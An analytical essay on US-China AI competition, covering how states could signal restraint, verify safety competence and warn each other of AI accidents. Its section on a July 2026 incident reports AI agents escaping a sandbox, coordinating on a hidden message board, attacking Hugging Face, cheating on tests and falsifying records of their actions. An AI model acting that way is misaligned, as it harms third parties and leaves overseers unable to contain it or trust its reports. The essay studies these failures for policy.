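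A state then does worse by racing alone than it would if both sides held back, and the race is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, read as their argument requires, are 10 for a state if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

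Another example in their paper implies a much stricter standard. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be safer only if Washington were more than 90% confident that China would not build one either. Much of the gap between 11% and 90% arises because this example leaves out war and the danger to democracy. The optimistic result holds only for leaders who take all three dangers seriously. A government that expects gradual progress, or trusts its engineers to keep control, need not accept it.

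### Five signals a state could send

The easiest signal for a state to send is a declaration that it does not seek dominance, but a racing state can say the same. Katzke and Futerman accept that a public promise puts a government's credibility at risk, but they doubt that any realistic promise could outweigh a state's interest in survival. A state's declaration that it intends to win may be more informative, because it frightens the rival and gains the government little abroad, though it may be meant mainly for a domestic audience. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that the American government is heard less on this subject than companies that attract investment by promising a great deal from AGI.

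Disclosing the largest training runs and the total stock of computing power is riskier. It can show a rival where to aim sabotage, reveal something of a developer's plans to competitors, and end any bluff about who is ahead. A racing state could report most of its runs accurately and omit one, or split a large run between several sites so that none stands out. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same volume, suggests tracking chips, auditing hardware and looking for the energy use that large runs require. These checks would make a big undeclared site hard to hide, so the disclosures would show how fast a state was building, but not what the models were for unless the hardware could attest to its own use.

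It is harder for a government to show that it has no secret state project, because it cannot directly demonstrate that something doesn't exist. It can let the rival ask about suspicious buildings and protect whistleblowers, but this would expose sites that have nothing to do with AI. Katzke and Futerman are fairly confident that a superintelligence project would leak. It would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers, and Soviet spies obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. Years without such signs are therefore some evidence that no separate project exists. But a racing government may not need one if private companies are already building what it wants and it can take over the result. Beijing could therefore conclude little from the absence of an American state project.

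A state that limits its military's use of AI makes a sacrifice that a rival's generals will understand, since a force that keeps AI out of targeting or planning may fight less well. But a state that hopes to win through a later breakthrough loses little by keeping today's models out of its weapons. It could also keep a civilian version ready. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, expect AI to cut the time needed to convert some civilian systems to military use from months to hours. These limits show how the armed forces operate now, and a breach might not become visible until a war.

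Restraint in export controls is the one signal on the list that a rival can check without inspecting anything, because it can see whether the chips arrive. It is also evidence that a state is not racing, since a state seeking a decisive lead would not want to supply its main competitor. The obvious way to fake it is to sell chips that earn money but are too weak to threaten the lead. Such restraint is also easy to withdraw. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, suspended a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension was to last one year unless extended. A concession with an end date shows that a government is willing to bargain, but it is weak evidence of what the government will do once it is stronger.

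### The dead zone and the proposed cartel

Most of these signals fail because an observer who sees the chips, buildings or software still cannot tell what they are for. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of two features. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell them apart. AI is also spread through the economy and the armed forces, so close examination exposes much more than the inspector came to check.

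AI inspections could expose far more unrelated secrets than nuclear inspections do. Inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry, which helps to explain why states let them in. An inspector checking whether a general-purpose model has military uses might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use. A rival could use these to copy the commercial product and look for weak points in the forces that rely on it. A government that wants to prove its restraint may therefore still refuse inspection, and its rival cannot tell whether it is protecting these secrets or hiding a race for decisive advantage.

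Katzke and Futerman accept this reasoning for AI in general but think a superintelligence project could be an exception. For now, such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and it would not yet be part of the wider economy. The state could protect other secrets by keeping its military's everyday AI in separate buildings. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that the project must look different from ordinary commercial work to qualify as an exception. Vaynman and Volpe expect private companies to keep leading AI development. If a company trains its next product and a possible superintelligence in the same data centre, the project falls back into the dead zone.

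Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military AI recognisable rather than control AI itself. They point to Cold War rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s armed forces had put missiles in hardened silos to protect them, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift more weight. These choices let outsiders tell a missile from a launcher, though neither was made for arms control.

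Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to produce a similar difference on purpose. Members would put verifiable digital marks in military AI, run it on distinct hardware, develop it on isolated networks and require it to make decisions in a way people can follow. They would audit one another, and a country that wanted military AI or security guarantees from a member would have to adopt the same standards. Companies would join to gain access to government buyers and to avoid being excluded. Vaynman and Volpe cite the American chemical industry, which faced possible losses of $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

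The most damaging objection to the cartel comes from a footnote in the chapter that proposes it. According to the footnote, the cartel can work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brings a limited benefit, and being first to AGI does not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries. But a government that fears decisive advantage believes that at least one of these conditions is false. The cartel could therefore steady an ordinary military competition, in which AI improves weapons little by little, but it would probably fail to calm the fear of domination.

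Marking military systems would also be vulnerable to cheating, because a dishonest state would leave the mark off. To find unmarked military systems, auditors would have to search civilian ones, which is the intrusive inspection that the cartel was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe also predict rapid conversion, so a civilian model that was honestly left unmarked could become a military one soon after the audit.

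Membership would also be in dispute. When three American AI executives backed a common slowdown in September 2026, the state-owned China Daily compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports the remark. A cartel designed in Washington would invite the same criticism.

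### What Washington and Beijing signalled in 2025 and 2026

The White House called its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*, though the plan also endorsed models that anyone can download and examine, which Sarah Kreps counts as a step towards openness. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, President Trump told Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia on 14 September 2026 that America had to beat China and that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax".

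In the RAND model's terms, a president who says this is telling his rival that A is large and c is close to zero. If Chinese leaders took him literally, they would conclude that Washington was playing a prisoner's dilemma and would not slow down, whatever proof of restraint China offered. They had some reason not to take him literally, since he spoke more favourably of safeguards when he met Xi in November.

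Two days before the "hoax" remark, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. But Amodei also wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese developers so that America would keep its lead. The Chinese Foreign Ministry accused the executives of "fearmongering", and the state-backed Global Times described the essay as an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

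This refusal is weak evidence that China is racing, because a country that is behind has good reason to reject a pause that keeps it there. The earlier example used invented values of 100 for being first and 40 for being second, with 18 subtracted for racing, and gave an assurance game when both countries started level. Suppose instead that China would have only a 20% chance of being first if both held back. Restraint would then be worth 52 to China. If racing while America held back raised its chance to 50%, racing would be worth 70 − 18, which is also 52. China would then have no reason to hold back even if it were certain that America was doing so. To reassure the weaker side, an offer of restraint would have to let it catch up a little or share in the benefits.

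Beijing's documents suggest that it does see risks in racing. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay in which the minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. On 14 September China also published a safety framework in which it warned of "recursive self-improvement", where AI improves itself, and asked whether progress might outrun human control. Amodei had cited the same danger.

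At least one Chinese adviser has since described a narrower form of restraint that he could accept. At a forum in Hong Kong covered in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, called development "paramount" but thought regulators could restrict systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He does not speak for the government, so this is only a possible opening for talks.

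US chip policy gave Beijing more concrete evidence of American intentions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and introduced case-by-case review. It also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. China could buy more than before, but the cap protected the American lead, so a state that wanted both revenue and dominance could have issued the same rule.

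On 16 November the Commerce Department moved in the other direction with its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of computing performance to a company based in China or another listed country, or to a foreign subsidiary of one.
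- Linked data centres that share work count together, so customers cannot avoid the limit by dividing a job between sites.
- The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that were providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned customers that comes with monthly reports on the chips shipped.

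Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the licence requirement extends to the United Arab Emirates. The rule also formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the old rule, so cancelling it was a smaller concession than it sounds.

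The November rule illustrates the dead zone. It relies mainly on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing involved. Apart from a limited exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, it does not try to separate harmless from dangerous computing. But it shows that a government can define linked data centres, count the computing they provide and require operators to know their customers. A scheme for disclosing large training runs would need the same tools. Under the rule, though, the information goes only to the US government, which collects it to keep China out.

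Beijing could not tell from the rule whether the United States sought dominance or merely feared Chinese military AI, since either aim could have led to it. Domestic politics could also explain the rule. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train their best models, so it can increase the fear of being left behind even if it is weak evidence of what the United States intends.

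Xi responded with public warmth at a summit three days later, which The Straits Times describes in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted there, thinks Chinese officials blame the curbs on divisions inside the administration and see Trump as the person most likely to stop them. China's Commerce Ministry still threatened countermeasures. If Beijing does discount hostile signals because the American government is divided, it has the same reason to discount friendly ones, since a promise from Trump would be weak evidence of what the Commerce Department or the next Congress will do.

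Mueller argues that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, which suggests a better use of chip policy. Washington could make access to chips a reward of this kind by saying what conduct would keep it open and then keeping to its terms. Policy changes in January and November of the same year make it harder to believe that Washington would keep to them.

### Whether a visible lead would do better

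Some American officials and executives would say that restraint is the wrong thing to show. Bessent called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Amodei wanted to keep one even while slowing down. The argument for this view starts from the dead zone, where a rival cannot verify restraint and so will not be calmed by it. A large lead is easier to see, and a rival that sees one may conclude that it cannot win a race or profit from a confrontation. The lead also protects the leader if the rival turns out to be cheating. Mueller supports part of this argument, warning that restraint will not necessarily do much to change a rival's established suspicions.

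In the assurance game, a lead makes the leader easier to reassure but its rival harder to reassure. Suppose a lead makes holding back alone less harmful for the leader, so that this outcome scores 1 instead of 0. The leader then needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will hold back, down from 67%. But the same gap makes restraint more dangerous for the rival. If holding back alone scores −2 for the rival, it needs 80% confidence.

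Sarah Kreps also argues that a fast race in the open could be safer than a slow and secret one. She blames uncertainty for most of the danger and recalls the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Rivals that could follow each other's progress in AI would be less likely to misjudge each other, and none of them would need to be far ahead. But she assumes that they can see test results and the scale of training. She also acknowledges that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it.

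A visible lead may be the worst position if AI can give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would tolerate a superintelligence project only if they did not understand its importance, did not know how close it was, or thought they might win themselves. A visible lead removes the last two conditions and leaves the rival with a motive to attack. If Fearon is right that AI cannot overturn nuclear deterrence, the lead is less provocative, but it also adds little to existing nuclear deterrence. The argument for a visible lead is strongest between these extremes, where AI brings gradual and useful military gains and the side behind can tolerate losing some ground. Even there, the lead discourages a challenge but does not show the rival how the leader will use its power. A leader that refuses to slow down can still follow Kreps's advice and publish the scale of its training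 runs and its test results, which would sacrifice some secrecy but little of its lead.

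## Showing that a state's AI developers are competent at safety

A government can believe that its rival is not racing and still doubt the rival's engineers. Since careless developers promise as much as careful ones, the government needs evidence of what they actually do. It has four things to find out:

- whether they test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before anyone uses it, including their own staff;
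- whether they contain the model during those tests, so that a failure does no harm outside the laboratory;
- how soon they notice that something has gone wrong;
- whether someone can stop the model and knows that they have the authority to do so.

Most of what developers publish is about testing. Foreigners can see much less of their work on containment, detection and shutdown, although an accident that crosses a border will usually involve a failure in one of these.

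### Who produces the evidence

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can show | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card: a document, published with a model, that reports its abilities and test results | The developer | Testing before release | The developer picks the tests and decides what to publish |
| Outside evaluation | A private organisation, on terms agreed with the developer | Testing; sometimes how a failure unfolded | The developer controls access and can remove secrets from the report |
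| Government institute's test | A state body | Dangerous abilities, including some that only people with secret knowledge can judge | The state is vouching for its own companies |
| Safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The developer, sometimes with outside review | How containment, monitoring and shutdown are meant to work together | One untested assumption can undo it |
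| Embedded evaluator: an outsider who works inside the company | An outside organisation | Daily practice, including failures during training | The company can end the arrangement and limit what the evaluator reveals |
| Statutory audit | An auditor whom the law obliges the developer to admit | Whether staff follow their own procedures | The law belongs to the state under suspicion, which can change it or classify the findings |

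System cards are the easiest of these to obtain, but a card normally covers a model that its developer is about to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, mainly to a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. A foreign official who had read every OpenAI system card would probably have learned nothing about that model.

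A government institute can ask for access earlier. The consultancy EY reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements in May 2026 that give it several developers' frontier models before release. But the same department writes the restrictions on China's access to chips, which makes CAISI's findings hard for Beijing to trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a joint test that the American and British institutes ran on an OpenAI model. A second opinion from an American ally would add little, though, because China has no obvious reason to trust a British assessment of American safety more than an American one.

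A sceptical reader can look for gaps in a safety case without trusting whoever wrote it, which is an advantage over a test score, but the reader cannot find every gap. In July, OpenAI's models combined previously unknown flaws to escape from a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) that the company had tested and validated. A safety case that relied on that sandbox would have been wrong even if it had been written honestly.

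Embedded evaluators and auditors come closest to seeing all four things. Statutory audits are more dependable at home, because an auditor with a legal right of entry can stay even if the company objects. That advantage is smaller when reassuring other states, because none of the arrangements in the table gives a rival the right to send its own inspectors, whereas the Stockholm rules did. Two governments could partly make up for this by letting each other approve auditors from a list, or by using auditors from a third country, though few developers would want such auditors in their most sensitive projects.

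### Voluntary promises in Washington and Beijing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers. First, companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes the problems.

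On paper, the accord covers more than testing. But the government doesn't appoint a common auditor and there is no single testing method, so one company could pass a demanding audit and another an easy one, and a foreign reader would have trouble telling which was which. Since the auditors report to the board, the foreign reader may not even see the findings. The accord would be much better evidence if the companies published the auditors' names, their terms of access and the faults the auditors found.

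China has a similar, older set of voluntary commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published them in 2024 with 17 companies as the first signatories. Bucknall and colleagues call the commitments safety-focused but translate their title as the "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an American official would need to ask whether a given promise is about keeping a model under control or keeping out intruders and forbidden content.

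Washington faces the same problem with CAICT that Beijing faces with CAISI. A body close to a ministry may be able to press companies to keep their commitments, but that closeness will make a rival state hesitate to treat it as an independent check on them. In either country, a company's signature does not show that anyone ran a test or could stop a model that failed one. China's September 2026 safety framework shows that its officials have thought about loss of control, which is useful to know, but it does not record what any laboratory did.

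Open models avoid some of these problems. When a developer publishes a model in full, as Chinese developers such as 01.AI do, a foreign government can download it and run whatever tests it likes, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else's account of how the model behaves. But the tests won't show how the developer contained the model during training, and the developer can't recall the copies after release. American open models have the same strengths and weaknesses as evidence.

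### The Hugging Face break-in as a rival would read it

The July break-in is the best-documented case of a frontier developer losing track of its own systems. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The company had given them weaker safeguards than its products have and meant to keep them off the internet and, in these tests, apart from one another. They got round both restrictions, and many of them, stuck on tasks that they could not solve, looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI gives these dates:

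- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- **4–8 July:** Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed its cyber tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another.
- **11 July:** The attack on Hugging Face's systems began.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly.
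- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the test runs.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and notified Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

A foreign government would find something to approve of in the first item on its list, since OpenAI was testing for a dangerous ability before deciding which safeguards the models needed. But containment failed, and detection was worse. The alert came eight days after the attack began, and the victim had gone public three days before OpenAI noticed anything. Drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

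OpenAI's record on stopping the agents is harder to judge. It started halting runs on the day of the alert, which is a reasonable response, but the main attack had ended a week earlier for other reasons. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then. Other agents spent the following week breaking into OpenAI's own network. The dates show that OpenAI could act once it knew, but not what would have happened if the runs had continued.

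Two staff from METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, worked on the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. The agents were copies of a few models, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. Some that found the board refused to join. Even so, a rival would notice that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate could divide up work on this scale for days before the company understood what was happening.

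### What the August reports added

OpenAI released its public account in stages. It published a first notice on 21 July and updated it on 29 July to say that it was working with METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike (OpenAI, 2026). It first described the message board on 5 August, in the talk that Willison used. It published its full report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, according to Fortune (2026).

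The most damaging new information was about the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with signs the company had missed or not acted on. OpenAI acknowledged that the team's observations in May should have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. It also said that it had not monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on these tests, though it used such monitors widely elsewhere.

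OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A foreign government should discount this claim somewhat, because OpenAI also says that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. The claim doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other kinds of misconduct. Under OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This is easier to check, because an auditor could set off a false alarm without warning and time the response, and a rival could understand the result without seeing the model.

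METR's report matters to a rival because OpenAI did not write it, though OpenAI set many of its terms. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier failures in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own network, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove anything from the report that was not already public, except the general terms of the engagement. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

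A suspicious reader would be more interested in two of METR's admissions than in these terms. The investigators say that, while drafting, they kept in mind that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, which was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

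In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small, but audits of AI developers usually depend on such records. If a model can alter them, a company can unknowingly give an auditor false evidence.

Hugging Face's own investigation is useful because it drew on systems that OpenAI did not run. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write its report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI and METR also conclude that the agents were trying to pass a test, though OpenAI puts more weight on agents searching for solutions, while METR thinks the attack was mainly meant to discover how the automated scoring worked. The broad agreement between the three reports is still more useful to a foreign government than any one of them alone, because it reduces the likelihood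 that somebody at OpenAI ordered the attack and blamed the software afterwards.

METR has since asked for stronger terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, and to be allowed to run the models and analyse the training data. A rival would learn more from such an inquiry, but developers would also have to reveal more of what they least want to share.

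### Whether candour raises or lowers confidence

A government that reads the August reports should think less of OpenAI's ability to notice a failure, since nearly eight weeks passed between the first observations and the discovery of the attack. It should also put more trust in what OpenAI reports next. A year without reported incidents is more reassuring from a developer that usually publishes them than from one that never admits a failure. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer will have a serious incident in a given year. If the developer publishes nine in ten of its incidents, a year without a report should lower the government's estimate to about 9%. If it publishes only one in five, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

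An admission earns this trust when the developer could have stayed silent. OpenAI may have had little choice about its statement of 21 July, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and might eventually have traced the agents. OpenAI had more choice about disclosing the May warnings, which few people outside the company could have discovered.

The effect of disclosure also depends on how the foreign government behaves. If it ranks other countries' developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed, the most secretive will look safest, and a Chinese laboratory that was considering a report like OpenAI's would have good reason to drop it. Mueller suggests that officials in Beijing may already doubt that a private American laboratory could control AGI, and those who do can cite the August reports as support. Disclosure will probably lower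 a rival's confidence at first, but it can raise confidence later if the developer shows that its repairs work. It should therefore include something an outsider can check again in six months, such as the time it takes to stop a run.

### Sharing a lock with the enemy

A state that doubts its rival's competence can also try to help the rival improve. The standard precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. From 1962 the United States disclosed the basic idea to the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Citing *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Bucknall and colleagues write that this was possible because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple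 enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the case that a record of contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation. Such contact matters most when a device is complicated, because an engineer can understand a simple lock from a description, but understanding a complicated one may take visits, questions and some trust between the experts.

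The transfer offered limited reassurance, because Washington could tell Moscow how a lock worked without learning whether Soviet engineers had fitted it. A state that shares an AI safety measure would also need a separate way to learn whether its rival uses it.

Few AI safety measures are as self-contained as a lock. Some are part of how developers train a model and may make it more capable as well as safer. The best candidates by Ding's test of simplicity are procedures such as the 30-minute rule, which one engineer can explain to another in a few sentences without revealing anything about how to build a model.

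The United States and China still have some of the expert contacts that RAND considers important. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has also been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety, they report, though most of that work has no foreign co-author. Official contacts are more fragile. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 to continue the discussion.

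### Which parts of AI safety rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work would be least dangerous to do with a rival. They consider the risks that joint work makes AI in general more capable, helps the rival catch up, exposes other national secrets, or gives the rival an opening for sabotage. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verification are less difficult than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

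Protocols do well because they mostly record what both sides already know. The paper's examples include a common definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights. The main danger is that states and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves. A common definition would still be worth some negotiation, because without one a foreign government cannot compare two countries' incident reports.

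Verification here means confirming a claim that a developer has already made, such as how much computing a training run used. This reveals less than an open-ended search. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Each side would have more reason to trust a verification tool it had helped design, but a rival that helped build the tool might hide a flaw in it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

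The most useful tool of this kind for judging competence would be an audit whose reported results outsiders can prove accurate, because it would make failed attempts harder for a developer to hide. But the methods are immature. Bucknall and colleagues call techniques for checking chip use nascent and mathematical proofs about language models' behaviour severely underdeveloped.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A joint computing centre for safety research could also be used to train dangerous models. Software for running tests is safer to share, and work on assessing how well monitoring and control systems perform has been judged safer too. This assessment work has deserved more attention since July 2026 because it concerns whether a developer notices a failure and can stop it.

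Evaluations are difficult for rivals to share because the techniques that get the best performance from a model during a test can also improve the model, and because tests of cyber or weapons skills may require secret knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. A government worried about accidents or loss of control probably cares least about these tests. OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test, the kind of test that neither country will want to share.

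These rankings are informed judgements from early 2025, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of cooperation. RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether and concentrate on risk-management protocols and incident reporting. The two agree on protocols, so Washington and Beijing could start with rules for containing dangerous tests while keeping the tests secret. The rules could specify which monitors must be running, how developers isolate the model, who may stop a run and how quickly. Each government could then ask to see the other's drill records without learning the test questions.

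## Warning a rival of an AI accident or loss of control

Containment will sometimes fail even where the rules are good, and an AI agent may then break into another country's networks. The officials who find it will see stolen passwords, unfamiliar code and traffic from foreign machines, much as they would if a foreign intelligence service had broken in. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if agents like OpenAI's reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

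Chinese specialists describe the same danger. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that major powers that already mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A Chinese scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina says malfunctioning AI could be misread in the same way. She thinks a sweeping agreement with Washington is unrealistic but wants the two countries to have a way to communicate about incidents.

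In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players acting as the President's senior security advisers faced a global cyberattack that turned out to be the work of rogue AI agents. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or somebody else, and therefore stressed the need to attribute such an attack quickly. A Chinese leadership might react differently, but any government would face the same choice between retaliation and cooperation. Retaliation might deter a state but would have no effect on a runaway program, while offering to work together to stop the program would be foolish if the other state had sent it.

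### From an escape to a joint response

Six things have to happen before two governments can deal with an escaped agent together:

1. Somebody notices that the agent has left the systems its operators confined it to. The developer is best placed to see this, but the victim may see it first, as Hugging Face did in July.
2. Investigators establish whose system it is. One company may have built the model, a customer in a second country may be running it, and the machines may stand in a third. If the model is open, its developer may have no idea who is running it.
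3. The company tells its own government.
4. That government warns the other one, through an office that somebody staffs at night and at weekends.
5. It offers evidence that nobody ordered the intrusion.
6. The two sides contain the agent. One shuts down the machines it runs on, and the other closes the routes it is using.

The third step is domestic reporting, which the nuclear precedents hardly needed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government that had promised to warn its rival of an AI's escape could first hear about the escape from that rival.

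The last step depends on the speed of the others. A late warning may prevent a war, but it will do little to stop an agent that has already copied itself across thousands of machines. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought the agents had spread so widely by the time the players met that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all prepared before a crisis.

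### What the Cold War and Chernobyl supplied

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, urgent messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments responded in June 1963 by agreeing to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. The agreement provided a fast line but left each side to decide when to use it. President Johnson used it in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, to tell Moscow that the American carrier aircraft flying towards the ship were going only to investigate. The message explained a suspicious movement, so Soviet commanders did not have to guess its purpose.

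In the American–Soviet accident agreement of September 1971, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless. Both sides promised to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. Two features of the agreement would suit AI well: a government could report an unexplained incident without waiting to finish investigating it, and the duty to report applied to the state affected by an incident as well as the state responsible for it.

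After the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident for nearly three days, other governments had little reason to believe what it told them about the scale of the disaster. The reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radioactivity on a worker's shoes. Swedish scientists could tell from the mix of radioactive elements that it came from a reactor, not a bomb, and the wind direction suggested that the reactor was in the Soviet Union. Moscow released a few sentences that evening, only after Sweden had begun asking questions.

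Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a companion convention on emergency assistance. Under the notification convention, if a significant release of radiation may reach another country, the state that had the accident must notify that country at once, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The initial notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident, and further information follows as it becomes available. Each member names a contact point, and the agency keeps its own open around the clock. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report if they choose. Armed forces would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

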